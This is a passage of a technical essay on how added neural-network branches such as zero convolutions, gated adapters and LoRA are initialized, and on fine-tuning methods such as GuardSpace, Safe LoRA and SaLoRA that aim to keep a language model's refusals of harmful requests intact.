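y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c)).

Here F(x; Θ) is the frozen block, with output y, and Θ_c are the copy's parameters. The condition c is an encoded sketch, body pose or other guide image, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the two zero convolutions.

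Both added terms are zero at the start. Z₁(c) is zero, so the copy receives only x. The copy has the same weights as the frozen block, so it also outputs y. Z₂ maps this y to zero, so the block outputs y_c = y + 0 = y.

Z₂ alone would make the start identical. Z₁ lets the copy begin with inputs like those its weights were trained on. A random Z₁ would add noise to those inputs, although Z₂ would at first keep that noise from affecting the final image.

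Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, notes that the branch's output goes only to the decoder, not to later blocks of the frozen encoder. For a given noisy image, the encoder therefore computes the same values as before the branch was added, even after the branch has been trained. The finished picture can still change, because the decoder's altered output determines the noisy image that the encoder receives at the next step.

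Developers have since adapted the design to newer image generators that use transformers, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. According to Lu, they now often prefer lighter adapters because copying whole blocks takes more computation.

### How weights that start at zero can learn

Weights of zero can learn immediately, despite a common objection to these methods. As the one-line model y = 3x + 0·r(x) showed, a weight's gradient depends on what the weight multiplies, not on its own value. Lu derives the same result for a single linear unit, out = θ · in + b, and also shows that the output changes with the input at a rate equal to θ. Earlier weights therefore receive no gradient through θ while it is zero.

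The same thing happens in LoRA. Let L be the loss and g its gradient with respect to the output h. For h = Wx + BAx, with W frozen, the gradients are

∂L/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ
∂L/∂A = Bᵀg xᵀ.

The raised T means that rows and columns swap places. At step one, B is zero, so the gradient for A is zero. But A is random, so Ax is generally not zero, and B changes. At step two, B is no longer zero, so A can change too.

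With single numbers in place of matrices, let W = 3, A = 2, B = 0 and x = 1. The model outputs 3, but suppose the correct output is 5. With the loss ½(h − 5)², g is −2, so the gradient is −4 for B and 0 for A. A learning rate of 0.1 moves B to 0.4, which raises the output to 3.8. It also raises the output for an input of 10, which was not in the training data, from 30 to 38. Now g is −1.2, and the gradients are −2.4 for B and −0.48 for A.

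A gated branch follows the same pattern. For y = x + αR(x), where R has parameters θ and g is now the gradient with respect to y,

∂L/∂α = g · R(x)
∂L/∂θ = α g · ∂R/∂θ.

If the gate α starts at zero and R is random, the gate starts changing at step one and the branch's parameters at step two. Khemais proves that if g is not zero, the gate's first gradient is non-zero for almost every random draw of θ, though this gradient may be very small. In LLaMA-Adapter, too, the gates change first and the prompts second. If the branch has no gate and its output weights start at zero, those weights start changing at step one and the rest of the branch at step two.

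ControlNet needs one more step. Only Z₂ updates at step one, because the gradients for the copy and for Z₁ are both multiplied by Z₂'s weights, which are zero. *UniControl* (2023), which adapts ControlNet to handle many kinds of guide image with one model, likewise explains that the weights behind the zero convolution have no gradient until after its first update. The copy and Z₁ can therefore update at step two. The small network that encodes the guide image sits behind Z₁, so it cannot update until step three.

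Because of this order, the model's outputs stop matching the base model's before the branch can use the guide image. After step one, Z₂ passes on a little of what the copy computes, but Z₁ is still zero, so the copy has not yet received any information about the sketch or pose.

### When two zeros stop a branch from learning

These methods work because each lets some of the new branch's parameters receive a nonzero gradient at the first step. If the gate and output weights both start at zero, the branch receives no gradient, because R(x) is zero in the formula for ∂L/∂α and α is zero in the formula for ∂L/∂θ.

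Khemais observed this failure in one of three runs. All three used the same initial model, the same data and the same random draw for the added block, and differed only in the gate and the output weights. Each run lasted 600 steps of plain gradient descent.

| Start of the added block | Gate's gradient at step one | Branch first has a gradient | Largest branch gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 0, output weights random | 0.0164 | Step two | 0.0328 |
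| Gate 1, output weights 0 | 0 | Step one | 1.65 |
| Gate 0, output weights 0 | 0 | Never | 0 |

The gradients appeared exactly when the formulas predict. The result in the third row needs little statistical support, because the algebra already implies it. The other two rows had only one run each, but comparing them is still informative. The largest gradient was about 50 times greater with zero output weights than with a zero gate. The zero gate had reached only 0.00027 by the end of the run. Khemais did not record the size of the branch's output in that run, so the block's contribution is unknown.

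ControlNet avoids this failure even though it has two zero layers on the path from the guide image to the output. The copy receives x as well as Z₁(c), so Z₂ has a non-zero input and its weights can change. Houlsby's adapters avoid it because their two matrices start close to zero rather than at zero. Even with initial weights around 10⁻⁷, the adapters could learn, probably because the team used Adam, which enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are consistently small.

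The same failure can go unnoticed in a larger system. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, adapted a frozen language model with 1.5 billion parameters to sort news articles into categories, using each reader's history. A trainable module compressed the history into eight vectors, which the model received both as a prefix to the text and through gated branches inside its layers. They tested four combinations of starting values, with three runs of 600 steps for each.

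| Gate at start | Output weights at start | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48.0% | 17.8 points |
| 0 | Random | 67.7% | 3.3 points |
| 1.5 | 0 | 72.6% | 1.2 points |
| 1.5 | Random | 71.1% | 3.1 points |

When both values started at zero, the three runs scored 27.7%, 60.7% and 55.7%. The team recorded gradients in only one run, and near its end the branch's gradient and gate were both exactly zero. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, did not help, because shrinking zero gives zero. The prefix kept training, however, so the model could still improve. Someone who saw only the 60.7% run might have concluded that the branch worked, but not very well. Romanova and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the accuracy differences, since the runs were short and each used only 300 test examples. It is more reliable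 to check whether the gate or the output weights have moved after a few steps.

They found a second way for zeros to limit a branch. In another version, they inserted the compressed history as extra slots for attention, and the layer that produced the slots started at zero. All the slots therefore began identical and received identical updates, the same symmetry that keeps exact copies of a unit identical in Net2Net. The branch could learn, but most of its capacity was wasted. After 600 steps the largest difference between any two slots was still exactly zero, and going from 2 slots to 32 changed accuracy only from 64.1% to 64.5%.

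### Comparisons with random starts

The largest reported benefit of an identical start comes from LLaMA-Adapter. Zhang, Han and colleagues trained it on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some with pictures. Accuracy was 83.85% with gates that started at zero and 40.77% with a random start, barely above the 39.83% expected from guessing. The training loss fell quickly towards zero with the zero start, but slowly approached 0.15 with the random one.

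Since the random version did worse on its own training data, this was a failure to learn the new task. The result is good evidence that the gate stabilizes training, but it doesn't show how much of LLaMA's earlier ability either version kept. The comparison also used only one kind of random start, and Houlsby's results suggest that a random start that changed the model's initial output less might have done much better.

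Another result from the same experiments shows that an identical start does not by itself determine final accuracy. With prompts in all 32 layers instead of the top 30, accuracy fell from 83.85% to 81.03%, although zero gates kept the prompts from having any effect at the start in both versions. Zhang, Han and colleagues attribute the drop to disturbance of the early layers, which encode the input words. That disturbance must have arisen during training, because there was none at the start.

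Diep, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later developed a theory of the method in *On Zero-Initialized Attention*. They connected the gated attention to mixture-of-experts models and proved that its prompts and gates can be estimated optimally from data. In their experiments, it outperformed ordinary attention even with limited training data. This strengthens the case that the design helps a branch learn, which is separate from whether it preserves the base model.

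ControlNet's ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a design to see what it contributes) bears more directly on protection. Zhang and colleagues built one version that replaced the zero convolutions with ordinary ones initialized with random Gaussian weights. They also built ControlNet-lite, a much smaller version that replaced each copied block with a single convolution layer. They gave these two versions and the original a sketch of a house with no prompt, a vague prompt, a prompt that conflicted with the sketch, or a full description, and showed six unselected images for each case.

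The full ControlNet followed the sketch in all four cases. ControlNet-lite, which has a single untrained layer in place of the large trained copy, failed when the prompt was missing or vague. With Gaussian convolutions, the full model performed only about as well as ControlNet-lite. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training had destroyed what the copy inherited from Stable Diffusion.

This is plausible because training cancels the noise by changing weights that were already good, as it does when a network is widened with a random new unit. But the experiment replaced the convolutions at both ends of the copy, so the results don't show whether the noise entering it or leaving it did more harm.

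The evidence also consists of sample images. In a separate user study, 12 people ranked the results for 20 sketches on a scale from 1 to 5. ControlNet averaged 4.22 for image quality and 4.28 for faithfulness to the sketch, compared with 3.93 and 4.09 for ControlNet-lite. Neither that study nor the paper's other numerical comparisons included the Gaussian version, so it is uncertain how much worse it performs than ControlNet. If it performs like ControlNet-lite, the difference is serious for users who supply only a sketch but may be modest for others.

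The ablation is evidence that zero convolutions protect the trainable copy from noise early in training, judged by image quality and how closely the images follow the condition. The original weights were frozen in every version, so they needed no protection. Zhang and colleagues did not measure safety behaviour, such as whether an image generator produces violent or sexual pictures more readily once it has a branch. The ablation also provides no evidence about whether a language model still refuses harmful requests after adapter training.

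Zhang and colleagues also observed that ControlNet learns to follow its guide image suddenly, usually within 10,000 steps. In their example, the model produced good images but ignored the guide until step 6,133. They credit the zero convolutions for the steady image quality. The zeros alone do not explain the long wait, since every part of the branch can train by step three. The images probably changed during those thousands of steps while remaining good, because Z₂ could change from the first step.

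Measurements after training are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion alone with a ControlNet guided by maps of labelled regions. The score for how well an image matches its text was 0.26 for both, and the aesthetic scores were nearly the same, at 6.32 and 6.31. But FID, a statistical distance between generated and reference images for which lower is better, was 6.09 for Stable Diffusion alone and 15.27 with ControlNet. These results are not directly comparable, because the base model had no region maps to follow.

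The control network in *ControlNet-XS* (2023) starts with random weights instead of a copy of Stable Diffusion's, so it has no trained weights for early noise to destroy. The paper still reports that zero convolutions "help to stabilize training", though it presents this as an observation and does not measure the effect. This suggests that starting the branch's connection to the base model at zero has some value beyond protecting a copy.

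In the experiment by Romanova and colleagues, however, silencing the added branch at the start brought no clear gain in accuracy. With random output weights and a gate of 1.5, the branch was active from the first step and reached a mean accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 72.6% and 67.7% for the two versions silenced by only one of these settings. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Silencing the branch through both its output weights and its gate prevented it from learning. None of the four versions started out identical to the base model, because the prefix was active from the beginning.

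## The case that an identical start is unnecessary

The random starts in the ControlNet and LLaMA-Adapter experiments disturbed the model badly, and training did not make up for it. With milder disturbances and longer training, several teams have found that a model can start out different from the base model and end up just as good or better. Some also argue that requiring an exact match slows learning.

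Most of this evidence comes from model growth, where engineers want a good large model and don't need it to keep behaving like the small one. The case for exactness there is also about efficiency. *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (Shen, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) argues that a growth method that raises the loss wastes computation until the model recovers. But the waste is small if recovery is quick, and a model that starts worse may learn faster afterwards.

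### Stacking layers

The simplest way to deepen a language model is to stack copies of all its layers, so that they run one after another. Four copies of a 6-layer model make a 24-layer one. Stacking changes the model's function. If the original layers turn a value of 5 into 8, the second copy receives 8 and changes it again.

In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared stacking with other ways of growing a model. They trained a model with 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, enlarged it to 1.1 billion parameters by each method, and trained each enlarged model on another 97.5 billion tokens. The baseline was a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with the same total computation. In the table below, a speed-up of 49.1% means training from scratch took 1.491 times as much computation to reach the same loss. A negative number means growing the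 model took more computation than training from scratch.

| Source of the new weights | Deeper: exact start? | Deeper: speed-up | Wider: exact start? | Wider: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of old layers or units | No | 49.1% | Nearly | −0.7% |
| A learned mapping from the old weights | No | 48.6% | No | −15.4% |
| Zeros in the output weights | Yes | 46.6% | Yes | −17.9% |
| Random weights behind a mask that lifts gradually | Yes | −25.7% | Yes | −13.8% |

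Stacking also gave the best average accuracy on standard language tests, 52.80 compared with 50.12 for the baseline. The advantage held at the larger scale of 7 billion parameters, where a stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached after 300 billion. The benefit came from the trained weights, since stacking copies of an untrained model did no better than training from scratch.

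These results are good evidence that growth can succeed without an exact start, but weaker evidence that exactness slows learning. Deepening with zeros came within 2.5 points of stacking, and Du and colleagues lacked the resources for the repeated runs that would show whether such a gap is due to chance. The masked method did much worse, but they suggest that this is because it was designed for growth in many small steps, whereas the experiment used one large step.

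Du and colleagues then tested exactness more directly by adding noise to the widening method that copies units. Each new weight was 80% of the copied value plus 20% of a random one. After 40 billion tokens of training, the noisy version was better by 0.27 on Wikitext perplexity and by 0.41 points on average accuracy. These gains are small compared with those from stacking, which beat the baseline by 1.25 and 2.68 on the same measures in the main comparison. The same amount of noise also slightly improved stacking, but larger amounts made it significantly worse.

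The ablation is a flawed test of exactness. Du and colleagues call the copying method strictly function-preserving, but they concede in their appendix that it cannot preserve the function through RMSNorm, the normalization step in their models. They therefore compared a slightly inexact start with a noisier one.

The loss jumps immediately after stacking, but the jump is smaller in modern architectures. *Beyond Sunk Costs* attributes this to pre-normalization, in which each layer normalizes its input and then adds its result to an unnormalized running total. Duplicating a layer in such a network changes the total only a little. In older designs such as BERT, which normalize after the addition, duplicating a layer causes a large, immediate drop in performance.

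### What later growth studies found

If a good start led to a good final model, engineers could choose a growth method by measuring the loss before further training. *Landscape-Aware Growing* (Karp, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by enlarging BERT from 12 layers to 16 in 30 ways. These differed in where the new layers went, how they were grouped, and whether their weights were copied from old layers or random. Each enlarged model then trained for 100,000 steps.

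The correlation between the loss immediately after growth and the final loss was −0.51, so methods that started with a higher loss tended to finish with a lower one. The method with the lowest starting loss ended at 1.7875, while the best method ended at 1.7461. The loss after 5,000 steps, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.98 with the final loss, and Karp and colleagues found that they could have identified the best method after 200 steps. They suggest that a grown model first adapts quickly to its new layers and then improves more slowly and predictably, and that the ranking of methods settles once the first phase ends.

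None of the 30 methods preserved the model's function exactly. The closest raised the loss from 1.823 to about 1.825, and even an equal loss would not have guaranteed equal outputs. The experiment shows that a low starting loss is a poor predictor of final quality, but not how an exact method would have ranked.

Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, makes the strongest claim against preserving the function exactly, arguing that it conflicts with learning. For a network to learn useful features, Bu argues, the values leaving each layer should be about the same size as those entering it. This requires weight matrices of a certain scale, which a zero matrix lacks. Copied and random layers have that scale, but they change the function.

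This is a strong argument against setting all of a layer's weights to zero. It is weaker against setting only the output weights to zero, which may slow the layer's learning at first but doesn't prevent it.

Bu's experiments still show how little an exact start can matter. In one, Bu trained a model with no transformer layers for 80% of the run, then expanded it to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters. This saved about 80% of the computation, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the loss of a model trained at full size throughout. The loss jumped so much at the expansion that the earlier training seemed to have been wasted. To check, Bu trained a full-size model for only as many steps as a grown one had after its expansion. The full-size model ended with a clearly higher loss, so the grown model had kept something useful. But a model with no transformer layers has only an input and an output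 stage, and must predict the next word from the current one alone. It has very little function to preserve, so its success with random layers is weak evidence about modifying a finished chat model.

Two smaller pieces of evidence come from models that were already quite capable. Choi and Gazeley (2024), in *When Life gives you LLMs, make LLM-ADE*, added blocks to TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters, and froze most of the original. They first copied the weights of neighbouring blocks, following *LLaMA Pro*, but report, without giving figures, that random weights scaled to resemble the existing ones performed slightly better. *Beyond Sunk Costs* adds a little noise when copying the parallel parts of a mixture-of-experts model so that the copies will specialize, much as Chen and colleagues did with copied units in Net2Net.

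Other evidence suggests that an exact start does no lasting harm. *Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks* (2026) describes adding one block with zero output to trained image classifiers of four sizes. After further training on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, the grown networks had an average training loss of 0.0066, compared with 0.0072 for networks of the same final size trained from scratch. The grown networks had already been trained before the block was added, so this is not a fair test of efficiency, but it suggests that the exact start did not trap them in a worse solution.

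An exact start may also give only a temporary advantage. Khemais compared a small transformer that gained a fourth block partway through training with one that had four blocks from the beginning. The task was induction, in which a model must continue a pattern that appeared earlier in its input. A training step with three blocks took 0.76 times as much computation as a step with four, so Khemais compared the models at equal computation, using 20 pairs of runs with different random seeds. At 16.7% of the total computation, the grown model's loss was lower, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.56. From 33% onward, the difference was not statistically significant.

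Khemais had committed to reporting the result before seeing it, which makes selective reporting less likely. But both models soon learned the task well, which left little room for a lasting advantage to appear. The experiment also compared growing a model with training one from scratch. It did not test an inexact graft, which might have had the same early lead or none.

### Starting LoRA away from zero

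The evidence from LoRA is closer to the case of adapting a finished model. Standard LoRA starts with matrix A random and matrix B at zero. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that starting both matrices with non-zero values makes training less sensitive to a learning rate that is too low.

Their argument considers what happens as n, the width of the layer, becomes very large. One training step changes the adapter's output by

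B(ΔA)x + (ΔB)Ax + (ΔB)(ΔA)x,

where ΔA and ΔB are the changes to the two matrices. For the adapter to learn efficiently, the first two terms should neither vanish nor grow without limit as n increases. The Adam optimizer moves each entry by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. The first term, which is the effect of training A, is therefore about n times η times the size of B's entries.

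If B starts at zero, its entries are only about as large as η after a few steps, so the term is about nη². If they start at a size b larger than η, the term is about nbη. Suppose n is 10,000. In theory, the ideal size of both η and b is then about 1/√n, or 0.01, and both formulas give 1. If the learning rate is ten times too low, at 0.001, the term falls to 0.01 with a zero start but only to 0.1 with a non-zero one. These are rough orders of magnitude from an analysis that assumes a single adapter and a single training example. In that analysis, a zero start has no disadvantage at the ideal learning rate, but the ideal rate is hard to find, and most schedules lower the rate during training.

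The experiments are consistent with this. Li and colleagues adapted T5-Base, an older language model, to four language-understanding tasks from GLUE, with three runs for each setting. Non-zero starts improved accuracy by up to 10% at low learning rates and by about 1% near the best rate. On one task, at a very low learning rate, they also made training almost twice as fast. The gains were larger for Llama 3-8B on commonsense and arithmetic questions.

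However, the models in these main experiments still started out identical to the base model. Li and colleagues subtracted the adapter's starting product, B₀A₀, from the base weights:

h = (W − B₀A₀)x + BAx.

At the start B is B₀ and A is A₀, so the two products cancel and h equals Wx. In the single-number example from the previous section, W was 3, A was 2, B was 0 and x was 1. If B starts at 0.5 instead, the product BA is 1, and subtracting it from W leaves 2, so the output is still 2 + 1 = 3. With the same target of 5, the gradient for A is −1 instead of 0, so both A and B can change at the first step. The gains are therefore evidence against starting B at zero, but they are compatible with an exact start.

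The subtraction has a practical cost, because the stored base weights are no longer the original ones. Removing the adapter without adding B₀A₀ back would leave a damaged model. If many adapters share one copy of the base model, they must all start from the same B₀ and A₀. (Some other methods derive the starting matrices from the base weights or their gradients.)

Li and colleagues therefore tested whether they could leave out the subtraction. Adding non-zero adapters to T5-Base without any training did not change its performance on several GLUE tasks unless the starting values were very large. They then fine-tuned models with and without the subtraction. Final accuracy did not discernibly differ at moderate starting sizes, including the usual one for A, but it fell significantly without the subtraction when the starting values were eight times the usual size. This fits the finding by Houlsby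 and colleagues that adapters work with small random starting values but not large ones.

### What loss and accuracy leave out

These studies all evaluate a start by the loss or by average scores on a set of tasks, and such averages can hide many changes. If a noisy start makes a model lose 30 correct answers on a 1,000-question test and gain 30 new ones, its accuracy stays the same although 60 answers have changed.

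Changes in rare behaviour are even easier to miss. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that starting noise removes every refusal. A score averaged over all requests would fall by only 0.1 points, while the standard deviation in Li and colleagues' GLUE results is as high as 0.4. The GLUE score might not fall at all, because the tasks do not test refusal. The results on the untrained T5-Base are good evidence that modest noise leaves ordinary abilities intact, but they cannot rule out a loss of refusals.

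Recovery also depends on what the model trains on next. After stacking, a language model keeps training on the same broad mixture of text, so lowering the loss repairs much of the damage. Fine-tuning data are often too narrow for that. If a company fine-tunes a chat model to summarize invoices, training on those invoices would not restore refusal behavior that the initial noise had weakened.

Even a full recovery does not help people who use the model before it has recovered. This hardly matters to a laboratory that trains a larger model privately for weeks before releasing it, but it does matter if a system stays in service while it learns, or if the modified model receives no further training, as with the stored past versions of OpenAI Five.

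An exact start avoids only the initial disturbance, and later training can do far more damage. Lok reports that after a model was expanded with new parts behind gates initialized to zero, its perplexity on the original Wikipedia text rose from 28 to 481 as it was trained on books and then code. A little noise at the start would be minor by comparison, unless it affected something that later training did not change.

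None of these studies varies only how closely the starting model matches the original and then measures refusals or any other safety behaviour. Li and colleagues' comparison with and without the subtraction would suit this test, because both versions have the same kind of adapter and only one begins with the base model's outputs. They measured accuracy; also measuring the harmfulness rate, before the first training step and at intervals during training, would show whether modest starting noise weakens refusals and whether the effect lasts.

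## The case for limits that last throughout fine-tuning

An identical start fixes the model's behaviour at one point on the training path, before the first update, and places no restriction on the thousandth. Some researchers conclude that protection has to come from something that still holds at the last step, since that is the model people will use. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, write this aim as a constrained problem. Training should lower the loss on the new task while keeping

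‖f(x; θ + Δ) − f(x; θ)‖ ≤ ε for every harmful request x.

Here Δ is the total change to the weights, and the double bars measure the size of the difference.

Their method, GuardSpace, combines a special initialization of LoRA's matrices with a fixed projector matrix that restricts every later update. To separate the two effects, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on school math problems from GSM8K mixed with unsafe examples, which made up 10% of the data. A moderation classifier then judged the model's replies to unseen harmful requests.

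| Adapter's start | Projector | Harmfulness rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain LoRA) | No | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special | No | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Zero | Yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Special | Yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

All four versions began with the same function as the base model, which had a harmfulness rate of 2.4%. The special initialization alone lowered the rate by 4 points, while adding the projector to an ordinary zero initialization lowered it by about 51. The team also measured the rate on a separate set of requests during training. It stayed near its lowest level for eight passes through the data with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven passes without it.

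### Updates that cancel on protected inputs

The projector relies on a simple fact about matrices. A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx, and after an update ΔW its output is

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx.

If ΔWx = 0, the output is still Wx, however large the update has become.

A layer with two inputs, one output and weights (3, 1) gives 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 for the input (2, 1). To keep that output fixed, we can limit weight updates to multiples of (1, −2), since adding c × (1, −2) changes the output by c × (2 − 2) = 0. With c = 5, the weights become (8, −9), and the output for (2, 1) remains 16 − 9 = 7. But the output for (1, 0) rises from 3 to 8, so the layer can still learn.

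To apply this to a language model, Zhang, Yang and colleagues run a few hundred harmful prompts through it and record the inputs X that reach each layer. From these they calculate a projector P such that PX = 0 and insert it in front of the adapter, so the adapter outputs BAPx. In the small example, P is the matrix with rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8), which turns (2, 1) into (0, 0). Training can then change B and A freely, because protected inputs become zero before they reach either matrix. Because the adapter's special starting values are not zero, the method also subtracts the starting product BAP from the base weights.

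If every modified layer has an exact projector, the guarantee extends to the whole network. On a sampled prompt, the first layer gives its old output, so the second layer receives its old input and gives its old output, and so on through the last layer. In exact arithmetic, the model's outputs on the sampled prompts therefore equal the base model's at every training step.

The guarantee does not cover unseen requests, even those that resemble protected ones. In the example, the input (2, 1.2) is close to (2, 1), but the update changes its output from 7.2 to 5.2. In a deep network, a layer's altered output becomes the next layer's input, so the differences can accumulate. If the sample contains only prompts, the guarantee covers the prediction of the reply's first token but not of later tokens, because the first token then becomes an input that the sample does not include.

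Protecting more inputs leaves less room to learn. In the small layer, protecting (1, 0) as well as (2, 1) would rule out every update except zero. Most layers of Llama-2-7B take in 4,096 numbers per token, so 520 prompts of ten tokens each would supply 5,200 vectors, enough in principle to span the whole space. In practice many of the vectors are similar, and a usable projector may have to allow updates in directions where the protected inputs are small but not zero. The layer's original outputs would then be only approximately preserved, even on the sampled inputs.

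In experiments, protection extended beyond the sampled prompts. GuardSpace's harmfulness rate on unseen requests was 24.8% with 120 prompts, but it fell to between 4% and 6% with more than about 220 and then levelled off. Averaged over three fine-tuning tasks, the rate was 2.4%, the same as the base model's. Plain LoRA averaged 40.5%, and its task accuracy was about two points lower. The training data for all three tasks included unsafe examples. On clean mathematics data the gap was much smaller, with rates of 2.8% for GuardSpace and 8.8% for plain LoRA.

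The same algebra can protect any behaviour that someone can collect examples of. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies it in reverse, restricting safety training to preserve general ability.

### Protecting directions in weights and outputs

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier projection method, does not require harmful prompts. It subtracts a model's weights before safety and instruction training from its weights afterwards, and uses the difference to estimate which directions in the weights matter for safety. After ordinary LoRA training, it projects the update onto those directions, but only in layers where the update points far away from them.

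After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers, 86.7% of its replies to harmful requests contained none of the phrases that signal a refusal. Projection reduced this to 6.7%, close to the 3.0% measured before fine-tuning. It also raised the model's general usefulness score from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10.

Safe LoRA limits the direction of the final update but guarantees nothing about the model's outputs. An update can satisfy this limit and still change how the model answers a harmful request. The method also needs a copy of the model from before its safety training, which developers do not always release.

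Hsu and colleagues' method may work partly by making the update smaller. The faster formula they adopt, VVᵀ/‖V‖, rescales the update as well as projecting it, so it is not a true projection. If V has a single direction and a size of 0.1, a true projection keeps all of the update that lies along that direction, while the formula keeps only a tenth of it.

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) build the restriction into the adapter before training. To see how LoRA affects a model's internal handling of harmful requests, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones using Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations. The classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer when they applied it to the model after LoRA fine-tuning, which suggests that the activations refusal depends on had changed.

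Their remedy is a fixed safety module at the adapter's output. They run harmful prompts and safe replies through the model, then find the 32 directions that account for most of each layer's output on them. If U contains these directions as columns, the module is

C = I − UUᵀ,

and the adapter adds CBAx instead of BAx. Multiplying by C removes whatever part of the adapter's output lies along the 32 directions. Suppose a layer outputs (7, 2) and the first coordinate is the protected direction. If the adapter would have added (4, 5), C turns this into (0, 5), and the layer outputs (7, 7).

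SaLoRA's module cancels part of the update on every input, whereas GuardSpace's projector cancels all of it on certain inputs. With SaLoRA, a layer's output along the 32 directions stays the same throughout training for any given input to that layer. The rest of the output can change, even on the harmful prompts the team used to calculate the module. Those changes alter the inputs to later layers, so the guarantee holds for each layer separately but not for the model's final output.

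SaLoRA also has its own initialization, which derives the starting values of A and B from the base weights and a sample of the new task's data, then subtracts CBA from the base weights so that the outputs are initially unchanged. This initialization mainly helps learning. With LoRA's usual initialization, SaLoRA learned less well than plain LoRA, probably because the safety module removes part of the training signal.

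The table gives harmfulness rates, in per cent, after one pass through Alpaca. The two figures in each cell are for adapters of ranks 16 and 32. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, trains the size of the weights separately from their direction, and PiSSA starts the adapter from the strongest components of the base weights. All of these methods initially compute the same function as the base model.

| Model | Before | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
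|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 / 31.7 | 23.7 / 25.3 | 31.7 / 35.7 | 15.7 / 14.5 | 3.5 / 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 / 13.8 | 18.8 / 16.7 | 17.4 / 18.1 | 10.1 / 9.4 | 2.9 / 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 / 8.7 | 10.1 / 9.4 | 13.8 / 14.5 | 8.5 / 6.7 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 82.5 / 71.7 | 64.5 / 66.7 | 83.3 / 86.9 | 63.0 / 66.7 | 31.7 / 36.5 |

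The last row confirms that SaLoRA does not simply preserve outputs, since Mistral's rate fell from 47.8% to 31.7%. Li, Si and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features of the model and so made the protected ones relatively stronger. The drop was welcome, but nobody intended it, so it offers little assurance about how the method would change the rate in another model.

In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 commonsense questions. Across three adapter sizes, SaLoRA's harmfulness rate was between 0.0% and 1.4%, while the other methods' rates ranged from 2.9% to 10.1%. It was also more accurate than plain LoRA at every size, for example 62.9% against 59.2% at rank 16. Llama-3.1 tuned with SaLoRA was about as resistant as the original model to an attack that adds an optimized string of text to each harmful request. Calculating the module and the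 starting weights took 0.12 hours, compared with about three hours of training.

Li, Si and colleagues calculated the safety module from 70% of AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and used the other 30% for the main test. The two sets are alike in style and subject, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of requests. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, retested SaLoRA with unsafe examples in the training data and found it much less protective.

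### Whether a good starting subspace is enough

An adapter's initialization can have a lasting effect if it determines which inputs the adapter responds to. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme*, distinguish two goals for such an initialization. One is to keep the frozen weights close to the original weights after subtracting the adapter's initial product. The other is to place the adapter in a subspace that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. They argue that the choice of subspace matters more, and that designers should find it from the inputs to each layer, because those inputs reflect all the earlier layers as well as the data.

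*LoRA-Null* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, shows that if A starts so that AX ≈ 0 for a sample X of protected inputs, then BAX ≈ 0 whatever B is. Freezing A and training only B therefore makes the limit last. If A is also trained, the limit can weaken, because the gradient for A is Bᵀg xᵀ and each step moves A's rows along the current training input x. If x overlaps with the protected inputs, A begins to respond to those too.

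They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on mathematics and then asking it factual questions from TriviaQA and NQ Open. The four adapters below have the same number of parameters, and none changes the base model's outputs before training begins.

| Start of A | A during training | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Trained | 45.95 | 1.16 | 42.99 |
| Random | Frozen | 45.45 | 3.38 | 35.86 |
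| AX ≈ 0 | Trained | 50.02 | 7.98 | 44.43 |
| AX ≈ 0 | Frozen | 51.20 | 9.70 | 44.95 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 52.51 on TriviaQA and 18.83 on NQ Open. Most of the benefit came from how A was initialized, and freezing A added a little more. This is good evidence that two initializations that both preserve the model's function can lead to very different amounts of forgetting. It is also a reason for caution about protected samples, since the model lost almost half its NQ Open score even though the team had built X from 256 NQ Open questions.

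The results appear to conflict with GuardSpace's, in which a carefully chosen initialization hardly reduced harmfulness without the projector. The difference may lie in the training data. Training on mathematics problems does not specifically push a model to forget facts, whereas training on unsafe examples directly rewards answering harmful requests. A well-chosen initialization can slow drift, but it cannot stop training from moving the adapter elsewhere if the data push it there.

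### Limiting the size of the update

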